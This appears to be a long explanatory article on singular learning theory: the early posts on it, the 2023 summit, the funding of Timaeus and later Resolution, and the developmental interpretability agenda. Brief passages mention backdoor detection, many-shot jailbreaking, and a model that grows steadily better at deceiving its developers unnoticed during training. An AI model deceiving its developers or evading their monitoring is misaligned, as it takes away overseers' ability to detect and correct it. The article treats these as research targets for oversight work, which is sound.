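In that post, Hoogland compared bounds for whole networks, bounds for single trained networks and predictions for groups of similar solutions. He reported that even for MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits, the best bounds on the error rate were about ten times the error of the best networks. For an ideal Bayesian learner with a lot of data, singular learning theory instead predicts the error itself. He concluded that this more or less explains why models can generalize, but not how they do it.

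Vinayak Pathak later challenged two of Hoogland's arguments, including his claim that empirical risk minimization (choosing the function with the lowest average loss on the training data) is fundamentally confused. Pathak considered it an elegant solution to a well-defined problem. He argued that if a coin is more likely to land heads, the best strategy is to always guess heads, and someone who does so may still know the exact odds. Hoogland replied that his own post was outdated and that he had tried too hard to be provocative.

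Pathak also disputed the claim that classical theory goes wrong by counting parameters. The VC dimension, one of that theory's central measures, counts the different ways a model can label a set of points, so duplicate settings of the weights do not affect it. Hoogland accepted that his own criticism applied instead to the Bayesian information criterion. He held that the VC dimension still fails because it ignores the data, even though the same network can generalize on real images and memorize random labels.

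### Carroll's course

Carroll published *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* between 16 and 24 June 2023, timing it to coincide with the summit on the theory and alignment, whose lectures covered similar ground. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the work, and Murfet edited it. In the introduction, *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, Carroll asks readers to know only basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus, and recommends Hoogland's post as preparation. Four technical posts explain the learning coefficient, the free energy formula, the symmetries of small ReLU networks and their phase transitions.

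In the second technical post, *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, Carroll gave the preference for simple explanations a precise meaning. He began with ordinary model selection, using 61 noisy points from a parabola. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a straight line scores 63.1, a quadratic 62.8 and a cubic 64.8, so the quadratic is preferred because it has the lowest score. A polynomial of degree 15 has the worst score, although it fits the points most closely. In this example the statistician has to try several models, but in a singular model the posterior similarly favors some regions of a single parameter space over others, with λ as the measure of complexity.

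Carroll illustrated this with a single parameter w between −2 and 2 and the excess loss

K = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴

Both w = −1 and w = 1 are perfect solutions. Near −1 the loss K is approximately 16(w + 1)², so λ = 1/2. Near 1 it is approximately 4(w − 1)⁴, so λ = 1/4. Integrating exp(−nK) around each point gives odds of about 2.9·n^(1/4) in favor of w = 1, or about 9 to 1 with 100 examples and 29 to 1 with 10,000. Carroll then made w = 1 slightly less accurate. With that change, the posterior puts more weight near w = 1 up to about 17 examples and more near w = −1 after that.

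These examples show the formal sense in which a singular model obeys Occam's razor. Between equally accurate solutions, the posterior comes to favor the one with the lower λ, and with limited data it may favor a simpler but less accurate one. Carroll wrote that this is why neural networks can generalize well, but qualified this with "sort of" because nobody had shown that stochastic gradient descent finds the regions the posterior favors.

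### A network with one neuron too many

The last post applies the idea to a neural network, using experiments from Carroll's master's thesis. The network has two inputs, one hidden layer with two ReLU neurons, and one output. Each neuron computes ReLU(w·x + b), where w is a pair of incoming weights, and the network's output is a weighted sum of these values plus a constant.

A second network of the same shape generates the data. Its two neurons have incoming weights (cos θ, sin θ) and (−cos θ, sin θ), and both have a bias of −1/3. At θ = 0 the weights point in opposite directions, so a good model needs both neurons. As θ grows, the weights turn toward each other and coincide at θ = π/2. The true function is then 2·ReLU(x2 − 1/3), which a single neuron can compute.

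At that final angle, the network can represent the function in two obvious ways. It can give each neuron an effective weight of length 1, or give one neuron an effective weight of length 2 and turn the other off. The effective weight is the incoming weight multiplied by the size of the outgoing one. Carroll sampled from the posterior at many values of θ, with four runs of 20,000 samples at each, and counted how many samples fell near each solution.

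At small angles the posterior concentrated on the two-neuron solution, but at about θ = 1.26 it switched to the one-neuron solution. The true weights were still about 36 degrees apart at that point, so the one-neuron solution was not exact, but it was accurate enough for the posterior to favor it as the simpler solution. When the weights coincided, both solutions fit perfectly and almost none of the posterior remained near the two-neuron one. The result agrees with a bound on the free energy that Watanabe proved for ReLU networks, where λ is not well defined. The bound measures complexity by the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the function, which is five for one neuron and nine for two.

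The experiment has limits, several of which Carroll pointed out. The prior favored weights near zero, which may have helped the one-neuron solution. The result held under a wider prior, but the sampler then became unstable. As θ changed, more samples fell outside both regions Carroll had drawn around the solutions. More importantly for deep learning, Carroll changed the true function, which stays fixed during a training run. He said that the theory does not easily explain sudden changes during gradient descent.

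A second experiment was harder to explain. The true network had three neurons whose weights summed to zero, so reversing all three left the function unchanged. Both orientations reproduced the function exactly, but the posterior put clearly more probability on one. After a calculation on a simpler case, Carroll speculated that the two orientations might have the same λ but differ in finer geometry. If so, λ alone does not determine which of two perfect solutions a learner favors when data are limited.

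Carroll had planned a further post on alignment but dropped it when its subject became a separate research agenda, developmental interpretability. In the introduction, he called the theory's application to alignment speculative. Someone who read only the course would therefore have learned why a Bayesian learner's conclusions change, but not how that might make an AI system safer.

### How readers took up the theory

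Some readers asked whether the subject needed so much mathematics. One commenter on Carroll's introduction proposed a simpler version in which a network's weights are a string of N bits. The more strings that produce a function, the more likely a random search is to find it. With 10 bits there are 1,024 strings, so a function produced by 256 of them has a share of 1/4, and a function produced by only one has a share of 1/1,024. The commenter defined a function's complexity as the negative logarithm of its share and asked what singular learning theory added.

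The bit-string version captures the preference for functions that many settings compute. But it gives each function a fixed complexity, so it leaves out the λ log n term. That term comes from also counting the settings that nearly compute the function, fewer of which remain competitive as the data grow. The commenter later turned the question into a post.

A more hostile reader of the Occam post asked whether the theory could predict which activation functions work well, and saw no evidence that training reaches the solutions with low λ. Carroll replied that Watanabe had settled the Bayesian case, that the connection to training was still an open question, and that very few people had worked on such predictions. Leon Lang asked about grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later starts to generalize. This change can take up most of the training run, so it does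 not seem sudden. Carroll guessed that a network goes through many small transitions in that time, each to an equally accurate solution with a lower λ, but had no experiment to support this.

Votes on LessWrong suggest that fewer people engaged with the mathematics than with the introductions. On the site's page about the theory, Carroll's introduction has 97 points, while the technical posts on Occam's razor and ReLU symmetries have 31 and 38. The post with the neural network experiments has 34, according to the list of Carroll's posts.

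Researchers also heard about the theory from one another. Filan first heard about it from Hoogland at an Effective Altruism Global conference, and politely encouraged him without taking much notice. Then other people began to mention it, including Quintin Pope, a guest on Filan's podcast. Pope's essay against Eliezer Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI linked to Hoogland's post attacking learning theory, and received more than ten times as many points as that post. Filan recalled that at some point in 2023 the theory was "all everyone's talking about", and he took a week off to attend the summit lectures. His account describes a small circle of alignment researchers, but it fits the timing of the posts.

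Some of these newcomers believed that the theory had already explained why neural networks generalize. When Skalse complained in late 2023 that Hoogland's chain and Carroll's title gave that impression, Carroll called the title ambiguous. He had considered writing that networks *can* obey Occam's razor but thought this would hide the main point, which was that their posterior concentrates on simple solutions. A linear regression's posterior does not, even though setting the model's higher coefficients to zero would make it simple.

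Carroll also defended the style of his introductions. Almost nobody knew the theory when he wrote them, so he thought it reasonable to attract attention first and explain the details later. The alternative, he said, was "caveating the whole topic out of existence" before readers knew what it was about. Skalse thanked him for the posts, which had taught him the basics, but doubted that most readers would follow the mathematics far enough to find the qualifications. Murfet largely agreed with Skalse. He had met people at the summit who thought the question of generalization was settled, and he said that posts that gave that impression did the research a disservice.

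## How did the 2023 summit lead to a funded research organization?

The Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit, for which Carroll had timed his posts, opened on 19 June 2023. Its organizers were Hoogland, Murfet, Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden, a physics graduate who had been chief technology officer of a trading firm. Soon afterwards they published the developmental interpretability agenda. They received their first grant in August and launched a nonprofit, Timaeus, in October. In 2026 Timaeus merged into a much larger organization, Resolution, which has a $160 million grant.

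### Two weeks in Berkeley

The organizers advertised the summit as *Singularities against the Singularity*, a pun on the supposed moment when humans lose control of machine intelligence. They wanted to teach alignment researchers the theory, start collaborations and develop tools, particularly for detecting phase transitions during training.

The first week, "The Primer", took place online. Lin (2023) announced in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* that the tutorials would stream from the Topos Institute and that anyone could register for free. The organizers aimed the lectures at people with the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree. Topics included thermodynamics, algebraic geometry and catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems where a gradual change causes a sudden jump. Other sessions introduced alignment and mechanistic interpretability, presumably for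 the mathematicians.

From 24 June, participants met in person at the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley. Shaowei Lin also mentions a second venue, a house on Piedmont Avenue, and gives 1 July as the end date, a day earlier than the organizers announced. The main subject was the toy model of superposition, a tiny network that researchers at Anthropic had built to study how a network can store more features than it has neurons. The model is small enough that mathematicians can work out much of its geometry directly. The advertised speakers included Murfet, Susan Wei, Lin, Gietelink Oldenziel and Hoogland, and the organizers planned a weekend hackathon to build tools.

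Lin argued that the theory might help people understand the knowledge inside an AI system and how that knowledge forms. Lin thought this would not solve alignment on its own, but that a solution would probably need breakthroughs of this kind.

In their Manifund application, the organizers put attendance at roughly 140 people online and 40 in person. They recorded over 30 hours of lectures and promised about 200 pages of notes. One lecture presented early results on phase transitions in the toy model, which became the starting point for the first project in the application. The organizers also credited the summit with turning Murfet's earlier sketch into a full agenda.

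More meetings followed that year. *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions* (2023) describes a workshop at the University of Amsterdam from 18 to 21 September for people from machine learning, statistics and geometry. Most of the workshop was about the new paper by Lau and colleagues on estimating the learning coefficient, a method for measuring real networks, with only a little time for the wider agenda. Less than three months earlier, the theory's advocates had needed to introduce it from scratch at the summit.

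A hackathon in Melbourne followed in October, and a seven-day conference in Oxford in November. According to Timaeus (2024), academics came to Oxford from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan, and senior researchers stayed for two more days to discuss long-term open problems. In the same update, the group said it planned to give talks in 2024, including one at a technical AI safety conference in Tokyo, and hoped to pilot a course on mathematical methods in AI safety at the University of Melbourne late that year.

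### The first grant

Funders had already paid for teaching materials. The Long-Term Future Fund had supported Carroll's posts, and Manifund's *What we're funding* featured a grant to Matthew Farrugia-Roberts for introductory resources on the theory as its grant of the week. Adam Gleave, who initiated that grant and runs the safety organization FAR.AI, cited an "explosion of interest" in the subject.

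Manifund gives experts, called regrantors, their own budgets for AI safety projects. Each can approve a grant without a committee, and Manifund says the money can arrive within a week of a recommendation. Hoogland applied for six months of funding on behalf of the four organizers. They had no other money for the project yet, but they had sent similar, broader requests to two other funders, Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

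The team promised to finish analyzing the toy model and to do similar work on induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. They would then look for phase transitions in other networks whose internal workings researchers already partly understood, and compare what formed at each transition with what was there at the end of training. They would submit the results to conferences or journals. They also promised a confidential assessment of whether the research could make AI more capable.

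The applicants described the project as a test of whether the agenda was viable, but they expected the evidence to "confirm" that it was and did not say what result would make them give up. They forecast concrete new alignment techniques within two years and thought the agenda could become one of the main branches of technical alignment research.

Four regrantors funded the project: Evan Hubinger, who gave the most, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd. Weinberg had considered a dominance assurance contract, a fundraising scheme that pays backers a bonus if the project misses its target, but instead offered to add 10% to what other regrantors gave. Hubinger accepted the offer.

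Hubinger had mentored Hoogland in the scholars program now called MATS, which Kidd co-directed. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review of Manifund's own grants, Richardson counts Hubinger's personal knowledge of Hoogland as an advantage, because a donor who trusted Hubinger could benefit from it. But because Hubinger already knew Hoogland, the grant was weak evidence of what outsiders thought of the agenda. Hubinger also became an adviser to Timaeus.

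Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund, liked the proposal because it was new and had a detailed plan, and because the research could matter a great deal if the strong version of its thesis was true. Richardson admitted to being poorly placed to judge how likely that was.

Accounts of the grant give different amounts, mostly because they date from different times or include different donors. The lowest, $112,000, dates from the summer of 2023, when Hubinger and Weinberg had committed money and Kidd had only just become a regrantor. The final total from all four regrantors was $143,200, which later accounts round to $143,000. The additional $31,200 probably came mainly from Abramovitch and Kidd. A third figure, $144,650, probably includes another $1,450 from other donors on the site. The founders gave the amount as $142,000 in October 2023 and $145,000 in 2025.

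### From a project to a nonprofit

The four organizers had been planning an organization since June, the month of the summit. They launched it on 22 October 2023 with *Announcing Timaeus*. The organization is named after a dialogue in which Plato matches the classical elements to regular solids. The founders acknowledged that Plato was wrong about this, but saw the dialogue as an early form of the idea that mathematics can explain nature.

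Murfet became research director and kept his university post. Hoogland became executive director, van Wingerden became head of operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel took charge of strategy and outreach. They hired two research assistants and worked mainly online. Another organization, Ashgro, acted as their fiscal sponsor, which meant it received and managed their grants. Six of the thirteen outside collaborators they listed were at the University of Melbourne, so the new organization still depended heavily on Murfet's group there.

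The founders wanted to recruit established scientists as well as do research. They thought that AI safety had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, and that a theory built on geometry and statistical physics would give mathematicians and physicists a way into the field. They said the strongest objection to their agenda was that nobody knew how common phase transitions were in training or whether they were a good target for alignment work.

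SFF gave Timaeus a larger grant later that fall. Manifund (2026) puts it at $455,000, while Richardson earlier gave a figure of $500,000. Manifund believes public comments by Hubinger and Kidd probably helped Timaeus get the grant. Hoogland agreed that the public record of the first grant had helped, since other funders could see who was backing the work and why.

In February 2024, about six months after the first grant, Timaeus reported that it was substantially more confident in the agenda. It had evidence that two small transformers learn in distinct stages. These stages were not necessarily fast, so its researchers had begun to call them "developmental stages" and no longer treated sudden change as essential. The evidence therefore supported a looser version of the original idea that structure forms in phase transitions. Timaeus also noted that two of the papers it listed were mostly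 or entirely complete before it launched, so its first funders deserve only part of the credit for the early results.

By then Timaeus had six people and enough money to last until October 2024. It paid well below the usual rates in AI safety, and it saw a shortage of senior researchers as its main constraint.

### Could the research speed up AI?

A commenter on Hoogland's first post had warned that a theory explaining how networks learn might help companies train more capable ones. The team conceded the point in its Manifund application. It thought the risk was quite low for the next year but was less sure about the longer term, so it budgeted for a fellowship to assess the danger.

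The team would not describe how the research might speed up AI. There is good reason for this secrecy, since developers could use such a list as a guide. But it left donors unable to check the risk estimate they were given.

When Timaeus launched, its founders said they were taking advice from other alignment researchers and would have "institutional forms" for handling the problem by the end of the first research project. They also discussed a second danger, that scientists they brought into alignment might end up advancing AI. They argued that scientists were already becoming interested on their own as the risks grew more visible, so outreach mainly affected when they started and what they worked on. This answer is reasonable for AI safety in general but weaker for singular learning theory, which few people in machine learning knew about until this group promoted it.

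Timaeus did not mention the promised assessment in its February 2024 update. The update listed talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies best able to use the theory to build stronger models had heard about it early. Filan returned to the question in a separate part of the AXRP interview with Murfet that May. In a funding request later that year, Timaeus said it would assess the risks of each project and decide case by case whether to publish.

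Richardson criticized a $200,000 grant to the research group Epoch AI partly because a new benchmark might help companies improve their models, but did not raise this worry about Timaeus in the same review.

### A smaller second round and larger grants in 2025

Timaeus returned to Manifund in 2024 with *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a request for $670,000 over eight months. Timaeus had raised $800,000 since October 2023 from Manifund, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. If that total includes the first Manifund grant, about $200,000 of it came from outside the two 2023 grants. The staff had grown to six and a half full-time equivalents, and the money would last until January 2025.

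Most of the new money would have paid for people. The budget had $355,000 for researchers, $145,000 for the core team and support staff, and $55,000 for computing. The researchers wanted to apply the local learning coefficient to safety problems in language models, such as how easily further training could undo a model's safety training.

Gleave supported the request but had doubts. Timaeus had assembled a strong team quickly, and Gleave gave it some credit for getting other interpretability researchers to study how networks change during training. But Gleave did not understand the theory well enough to judge the approach, and wanted stronger evidence because other elegant theories, such as the neural tangent kernel, had explained less than people hoped. Gleave expected the team to notice if the work reached a dead end, and to move to something else. Gleave also disclosed two conflicts of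 interest: informally advising Timaeus about once a month, and running the organization whose shared office Hoogland used.

The request brought in $80,680, about 12% of the target. In August 2026 Hoogland reported on its four main projects. Timaeus had not built the proposed detector for backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers), although someone else had succeeded with a closely related method. It had dropped a project on many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples to get around a model's safeguards. A project on simplicity and deceptive alignment produced a position paper and led to further research. Timaeus developed the fourth project, a test of how a model reaches its answers, with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. It never published the test, but some of the ideas went into a paper on compressing models. Hoogland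 attributed the departures from the plan to the lack of money and the changes of priority that are normal in research.

Larger funders gave Timaeus more money. Open Philanthropy, one of the biggest funders of AI safety, lists $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* dates the money to January 2025 and divides it into two grants. It quotes the funder's reason, that singular learning theory might show how training data and a network's design determine the way the network generalizes, which could be useful for alignment. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's later name, gave Timaeus $1.5 million and $2 million in 2025. The smaller sum is probably the same $1,557,000.

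Timaeus (2025) reported a staff of eight, soon to be as many as twelve, and about $2.5 million for the year. It had estimated the learning coefficient in models with billions of parameters, which removed one of its main practical worries. But it said it had not been able to apply its research directly to safety until recently. It was still working with AISI on the first two such uses and hoped to show concrete safety improvements in leading models within six to twelve months. The 2023 application's forecast of new alignment techniques by about mid-2025 was therefore probably too optimistic.

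### Sequent, Resolution and $160 million

In June 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from AISI's alignment team to form a nonprofit named Sequent. Two weeks later the founders discovered that a friend's company already had that name, and changed theirs to Resolution. Resolution says its new name refers both to a method of generating proofs in logic and to the resolution of singularities, the operation at the center of Watanabe's theory.

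Resolution's launch post lists seven founders. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads the research, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau also came from AISI. Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. They planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with a main office in Berkeley and other staff working from places such as London and Melbourne.

The founders believe that superintelligent AI may arrive within a few years and that AI companies' mostly experimental methods will not give enough confidence in advance that it is safe. They want to pursue several theoretical approaches at once, with AI systems doing much of the research. They admit that every approach could fail. They chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so they could speak freely if they found alignment was too hard.

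Singular learning theory is one approach among several. The founders hope it will show when to intervene in a network's training, which they compare to finding the right knobs. The theory does not specify what behavior to aim for, so for that they look to scalable oversight, Irving's field. It uses methods such as debates between AI systems to help people supervise models that may be more capable than they are. The founders may also fund other areas, including game theory and research on the personas that models adopt.

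Resolution later announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its only funder at the start. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organization needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The founders had hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
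|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | Hoogland's team | $143,200 |
| Fall 2023 | SFF | Timaeus | $455,000 |
| 2024 | Donors on Manifund | Timaeus | $80,680 |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Timaeus | $1,557,000 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | Timaeus | about $2 million |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million |

The table leaves out smaller grants and those whose amounts are unclear, including money from the Long-Term Future Fund and AISI.

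Resolution plans to publish quickly and openly by default, after reviewing its work for dual use, meaning the potential for harm as well as benefit. The old worry about capabilities has become more practical because the Timaeus researchers now want to control what networks learn as well as understand it. A reliable method of control would be valuable to any AI developer, whatever its aims.

### A computer-checked proof of Hironaka's theorem

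In October 2026 Resolution completed a formal proof of Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, which underlies Watanabe's formulas. The proof is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Clark (2026) describes Resolution's method in *Import AI 478*. A researcher first worked with AI agents on two plans, a short one for people to read and a 112-page one that broke the existing proof into small steps. An AI agent then took charge of the second plan and assigned other agents to work out the mathematics, write the Lean code and check that the work stayed on course.

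The project took about a week and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. The agents read around 100 billion tokens and wrote about 300 million. The system had already processed 90% of the tokens they read and could reuse them cheaply. Resolution estimated the cost at $135,000, or roughly 23 cents per line. The regrantors had given slightly more than $135,000 for the whole six-month project in 2023.

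Mathematicians had accepted Hironaka's theorem for decades, so the proof is useful mainly because AI systems can now use the theorem as a checked component in new proofs. Resolution has already used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory. It hopes further automated work will help researchers better understand the sampling procedure they use to estimate learning coefficients, and eventually help them shape what models learn. The proof does not settle whether Watanabe's results apply to ordinary training.

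### What was the first grant worth?

Manifund has used the Resolution grant to value its early support for Timaeus as if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold return. On that basis, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting program had spent in total.

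This is a funder's assessment of its own grant, and it depends heavily on its assumptions. Manifund chose 20% as a cautious share, since about half of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus but Irving's reputation may have attracted much of the money. The return would be 27-fold with a 10% share and 133-fold with a 50% share. With a 20% share and only the guaranteed $108 million counted, the return falls to 36-fold.

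Manifund also treats each year's donations as a single investment round and assumes that every round sells the same fraction of the organization. If a startup sells 10% for $1 million, investors value it at $10 million. If it later sells another 10% for $53 million, its value has risen 53-fold. But each new round reduces the fraction that earlier investors own. If 10% were sold in each of the three years after 2023, the first donors would keep about 73% of their original share, and their return would be about 39-fold.

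More importantly, the calculation measures how much money a later funder gave, not whether the research made AI safer, and in this case a single funder set the price. Manifund used the calculation to argue for rewarding people who find good projects early, and a rough figure may be enough for that purpose.

In an earlier review, Richardson claimed less, writing that Timaeus would probably have found its later funding without Manifund, but that the first grant let it start several months sooner and with more financial security. Hoogland also said the money let the team start months earlier.

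## What did the developmental interpretability agenda propose?

On 12 July 2023, less than two weeks after the summit, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden published their research agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, which expanded Murfet's earlier sketch on metauni. They proposed to study how a network's internal structure forms during training, one change at a time, whereas most interpretability researchers studied finished networks.

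The argument for developmental interpretability assumes that much of the important structure in a network forms in phase transitions, and that there are few enough transitions for researchers to study them one by one. It also assumes that singular learning theory provides measurements that show when and where the transitions happen, and that working out what changed at each one is easier than interpreting a finished network all at once.

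The four acknowledged that the idea of looking back through training already existed. Naomi Saphra had proposed much the same in her essay *Interpretability Creationism*. She urged researchers to repeat any analysis of a trained model on several checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different points in training). Hoogland said his team's agenda differed mainly in its emphasis on the phase transitions that Watanabe's theory describes.

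### Induction heads and superposition

Two discoveries at Anthropic motivated the agenda. Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported one of them in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Language models contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Some of these, called induction heads, help a model repeat sequences from earlier in the text. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and, a page later, "Ada" again, a model with induction heads will tend to predict "Lovelace", even if the name never appeared in its training data.

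This requires two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information about the preceding word to each word's vector, so the vector for "Lovelace" shows that "Ada" came before it. At the second "Ada", the later head finds the word that followed the earlier "Ada" and raises its probability.

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appear within a short period early in training. During the same period, the model gets much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and its loss curve has a small bump. The 2023 agenda depended on finding more cases in which a new mechanism, a new ability and a visible change in the loss appear together.

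The other example came from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. Their network receives a list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero at any one time. It has to compress the list into fewer hidden values and then reconstruct it. With five features and two hidden values, each feature becomes an arrow in a plane. The network could give two features perpendicular arrows and ignore the other three, or keep all five by pointing their arrows at the corners of a regular pentagon.

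In the pentagon, neighboring arrows overlap, so a feature partly activates its neighbors. The network can remove this interference by subtracting a constant from each output and setting negative results to zero. If each arrow has a length of about 1.2 and the constant is about 0.45, the network reproduces any single feature of size 1 exactly. But if two neighboring features are both 1, each comes out at about 1.45. Storing extra features this way, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition, therefore helps only when features are rarely active together. During training, the loss can stay almost flat for a long time and then drop as the arrows rearrange.

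In the comments on *Announcing Timaeus*, one of the researchers said these examples differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. When induction heads form, they change how the whole network computes, so the change is easy to notice. Adding one more feature to a crowded set in a large network would be a tiny change, and detecting it might take a lot of computing power and much better tools.

### Why build on phase transitions?

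Hoogland and his coauthors gave three reasons for studying sudden changes in neural networks. First, researchers had already reported them in several kinds of network, including the chess program AlphaZero. Second, they expected such changes to be easy to find, because at some transitions in physics, measurable quantities go to infinity while large-scale order appears. Third, they hoped that the same transitions would occur in many networks. Interpretability researchers need structures that recur from one network to the next, much as biologists rely on the organs of every mouse fitting together in the same way and doing the same jobs, even though each mouse is unique.

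The second and third reasons are based on the physics of second-order transitions. But as Murfet explained a few months later, the transitions that singular learning theory predicts as data accumulate are first-order. At a first-order transition, quantities typically jump instead of going to infinity. A jump can also be easy to detect, but the physicists' results about universal behavior do not automatically apply to first-order transitions.

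A larger gap between the theory and the examples was that Watanabe's transitions happen to a posterior distribution over weights, while a training run has only one set of weights at a time. The four conceded that physics has no notion of a phase transition in a single particle, the closest physical counterpart of a training run. They still conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training were transitions in Watanabe's sense, reasoning that the shape of the loss landscape governs both the posterior and the training run.

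In October 2023, a commenter on the Timaeus announcement objected that they knew of many S-shaped loss curves, which are flat, then steep, then flat again, but of no proven phase transition in the training of a realistic network. An S-shape can arise just because a task needs two components that are useless without each other. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss is (1 − ab)², so training must bring their product to 1. Both weights start at 0.0001. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so at first neither moves much. If the weights follow the gradient continuously, the product takes about 4.1 units of time to reach 0.1 and only another 1.1 to reach 0.9. Induction heads, which need two cooperating parts, might appear suddenly for the same reason.

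Murfet replied by distinguishing two meanings of the term. Both involve critical points of the loss, where the slope is zero in every direction. In a dynamical transition, the weights are influenced by one critical point for a while and then by another. In a Bayesian transition, the posterior moves from around one critical point to around another at some sample size. Murfet proposed that many dynamical transitions have a Bayesian one behind them. With enough data, he said, the only real obstacle is that the new solution must have a higher local learning coefficient than the old one.

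The example of solutions A and B, with losses of 0.10 and 0.05, shows why. The posterior concentrated on A at first because A's λ was 5 and B's was 20. If B's λ had been below 5, B would have been both simpler and more accurate, and the posterior would have concentrated on B from the start. Researchers can therefore estimate λ before and after a sudden change in training and check whether it rises. A rise would be evidence that a Bayesian transition exists, but it would not show that the transition caused the change. Murfet acknowledged that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in realistic networks, though he was reasonably confident that they exist.

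### The plan and the ways it could fail

The agenda had two phases. The first, which the four called sanity checks, was the six-month project they also described in their Manifund application. In the second, theorists and experimentalists would together develop finer measurements of what forms at each transition.

In the first phase, researchers would track the losses, the learning coefficient and the singular fluctuation, a second quantity from Watanabe's theory that reflects how the losses on different examples vary together. They would save checkpoints around each transition and try to sort the weights into three groups, using terms from catastrophe theory. Control variables change gradually and cause the transition, state variables change abruptly in response, and the remaining weights are irrelevant to it. The researchers would then apply ordinary interpretability methods to the checkpoints.

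The four listed the simplest ways they could be wrong:

- Transitions may be too infrequent. Large structures such as induction heads would form in transitions, but the network would learn almost everything else gradually.
- They may be too frequent. Some part of the network would always be changing, and researchers would have no good way to decide which changes deserved attention.
- They may be too large. If most transitions involve most of the network, interpreting each one is as hard as interpreting the whole.
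- They may be too isolated. Researchers might understand many separate structures but have no way to combine them into an account of the finished model.

They offered evidence only against transitions being too large. They cited other researchers' findings that a network can learn well when its weights can move in only a few directions, and that a classifier with k categories mostly learns within a space of about k dimensions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single direction in weight space can involve every weight in the network, so a change with few dimensions can still be spread over the whole model. They also cited the success of pruning, in which engineers delete many of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. Pruning is better evidence that some computations are confined to a small part of the network.

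The list made the agenda easier to criticize than most research proposals because it specified which results would count against it. But it had no numbers. The four wrote that "enough" structure had to form in transitions for the approach to be useful, but they didn't say what share would be enough or how to measure it.

In the comments on the announcement, one of the researchers later described another way the agenda could fail. There might be a few large, obvious transitions and many tiny ones, with a wide gap in size between them. If the changes that matter for alignment are all among the tiny ones, researchers might be unable to find them with a reasonable amount of computing power. The same comment dismissed the worry that small transitions would overwhelm researchers, because small transitions are hard to see. That difficulty would spare researchers false alarms, but it would also let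 a small, dangerous change go unnoticed.

### How the agenda was meant to help alignment

Many alignment proposals already depended on progress in interpretability. A developer might want to know whether a model hides its real answer, which concepts it uses when it plans, or whether it can tell testing from real use. Behavioral tests cannot settle these questions, since two networks can pass the same tests by different methods. Similarly, no practical number of trial inputs can prove that a program always works.

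In the modest version of the agenda, this work would require less effort. Interpretability researchers would know when a network's structure had changed and which weights had changed, so they could examine only those weights at that moment. Developers could also run safety tests at the right times. In the ambitious version, developers would recognize that a dangerous capability such as deception was forming, and intervene or stop the training run.

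A rise in the learning coefficient shows that a network has become more complex, but not whether it has learned grammar or deception. The ambitious version of the agenda would therefore also require researchers to interpret the new structure quickly enough to act on what they find.

Mikhail Samin asked whether the warning could come early enough for researchers to recognize an algorithm in advance in cases of grokking, where a network may slowly assemble the algorithm long before its test results improve. Murfet answered that performance on training and test data lags behind the underlying transition. In the toy model, the learning coefficient seemed to show earlier that a transition was under way, but he did not know whether it would be early enough in the case Samin described. He guessed that researchers could learn what they needed from the transition itself, without replaying the training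 step by step. Samin also asked whether such foresight would help people build more capable AI, but Murfet did not answer that question.

More speculatively, the four wondered whether the history of a network's phase transitions could serve as a record of how the network was built. The idea drew on Murfet's background in logic, where the Curry–Howard correspondence identifies certain simple programs with proofs. Such a program amounts to a record of its own construction from basic parts by fixed rules, and in a network each phase transition would play the role of one rule. The history of transitions would describe the network's general form, and the network's more particular knowledge, such as what things look like, would fill in the content. The four had no such theory for neural networks, but Murfet's circle had done some preliminary work on simpler learning machines.

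### What if the important changes are gradual?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought that the four had understated their case. While a network changes slowly, people can observe its behavior, predict how it will change, and respond in time. Those predictions suddenly fail at a phase transition, so Wentworth argued that safety researchers most need to detect these transitions, even if most learning is gradual.

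Wentworth's argument removes one of the agenda's own failure conditions, since the amount of structure that forms in transitions does not matter if the dangerous part forms there. But it assumes that somebody is measuring the relevant behavior during the gradual periods. A model could become steadily better at deceiving its developers without their noticing, if they had not thought to measure it. The argument also depends on transitions being fast, which the agenda's own researchers had stopped requiring by February 2024. Timaeus suggested that training steps are the wrong unit of time for development. That may be so, but developers who want to stop a training run have to work with ordinary time.

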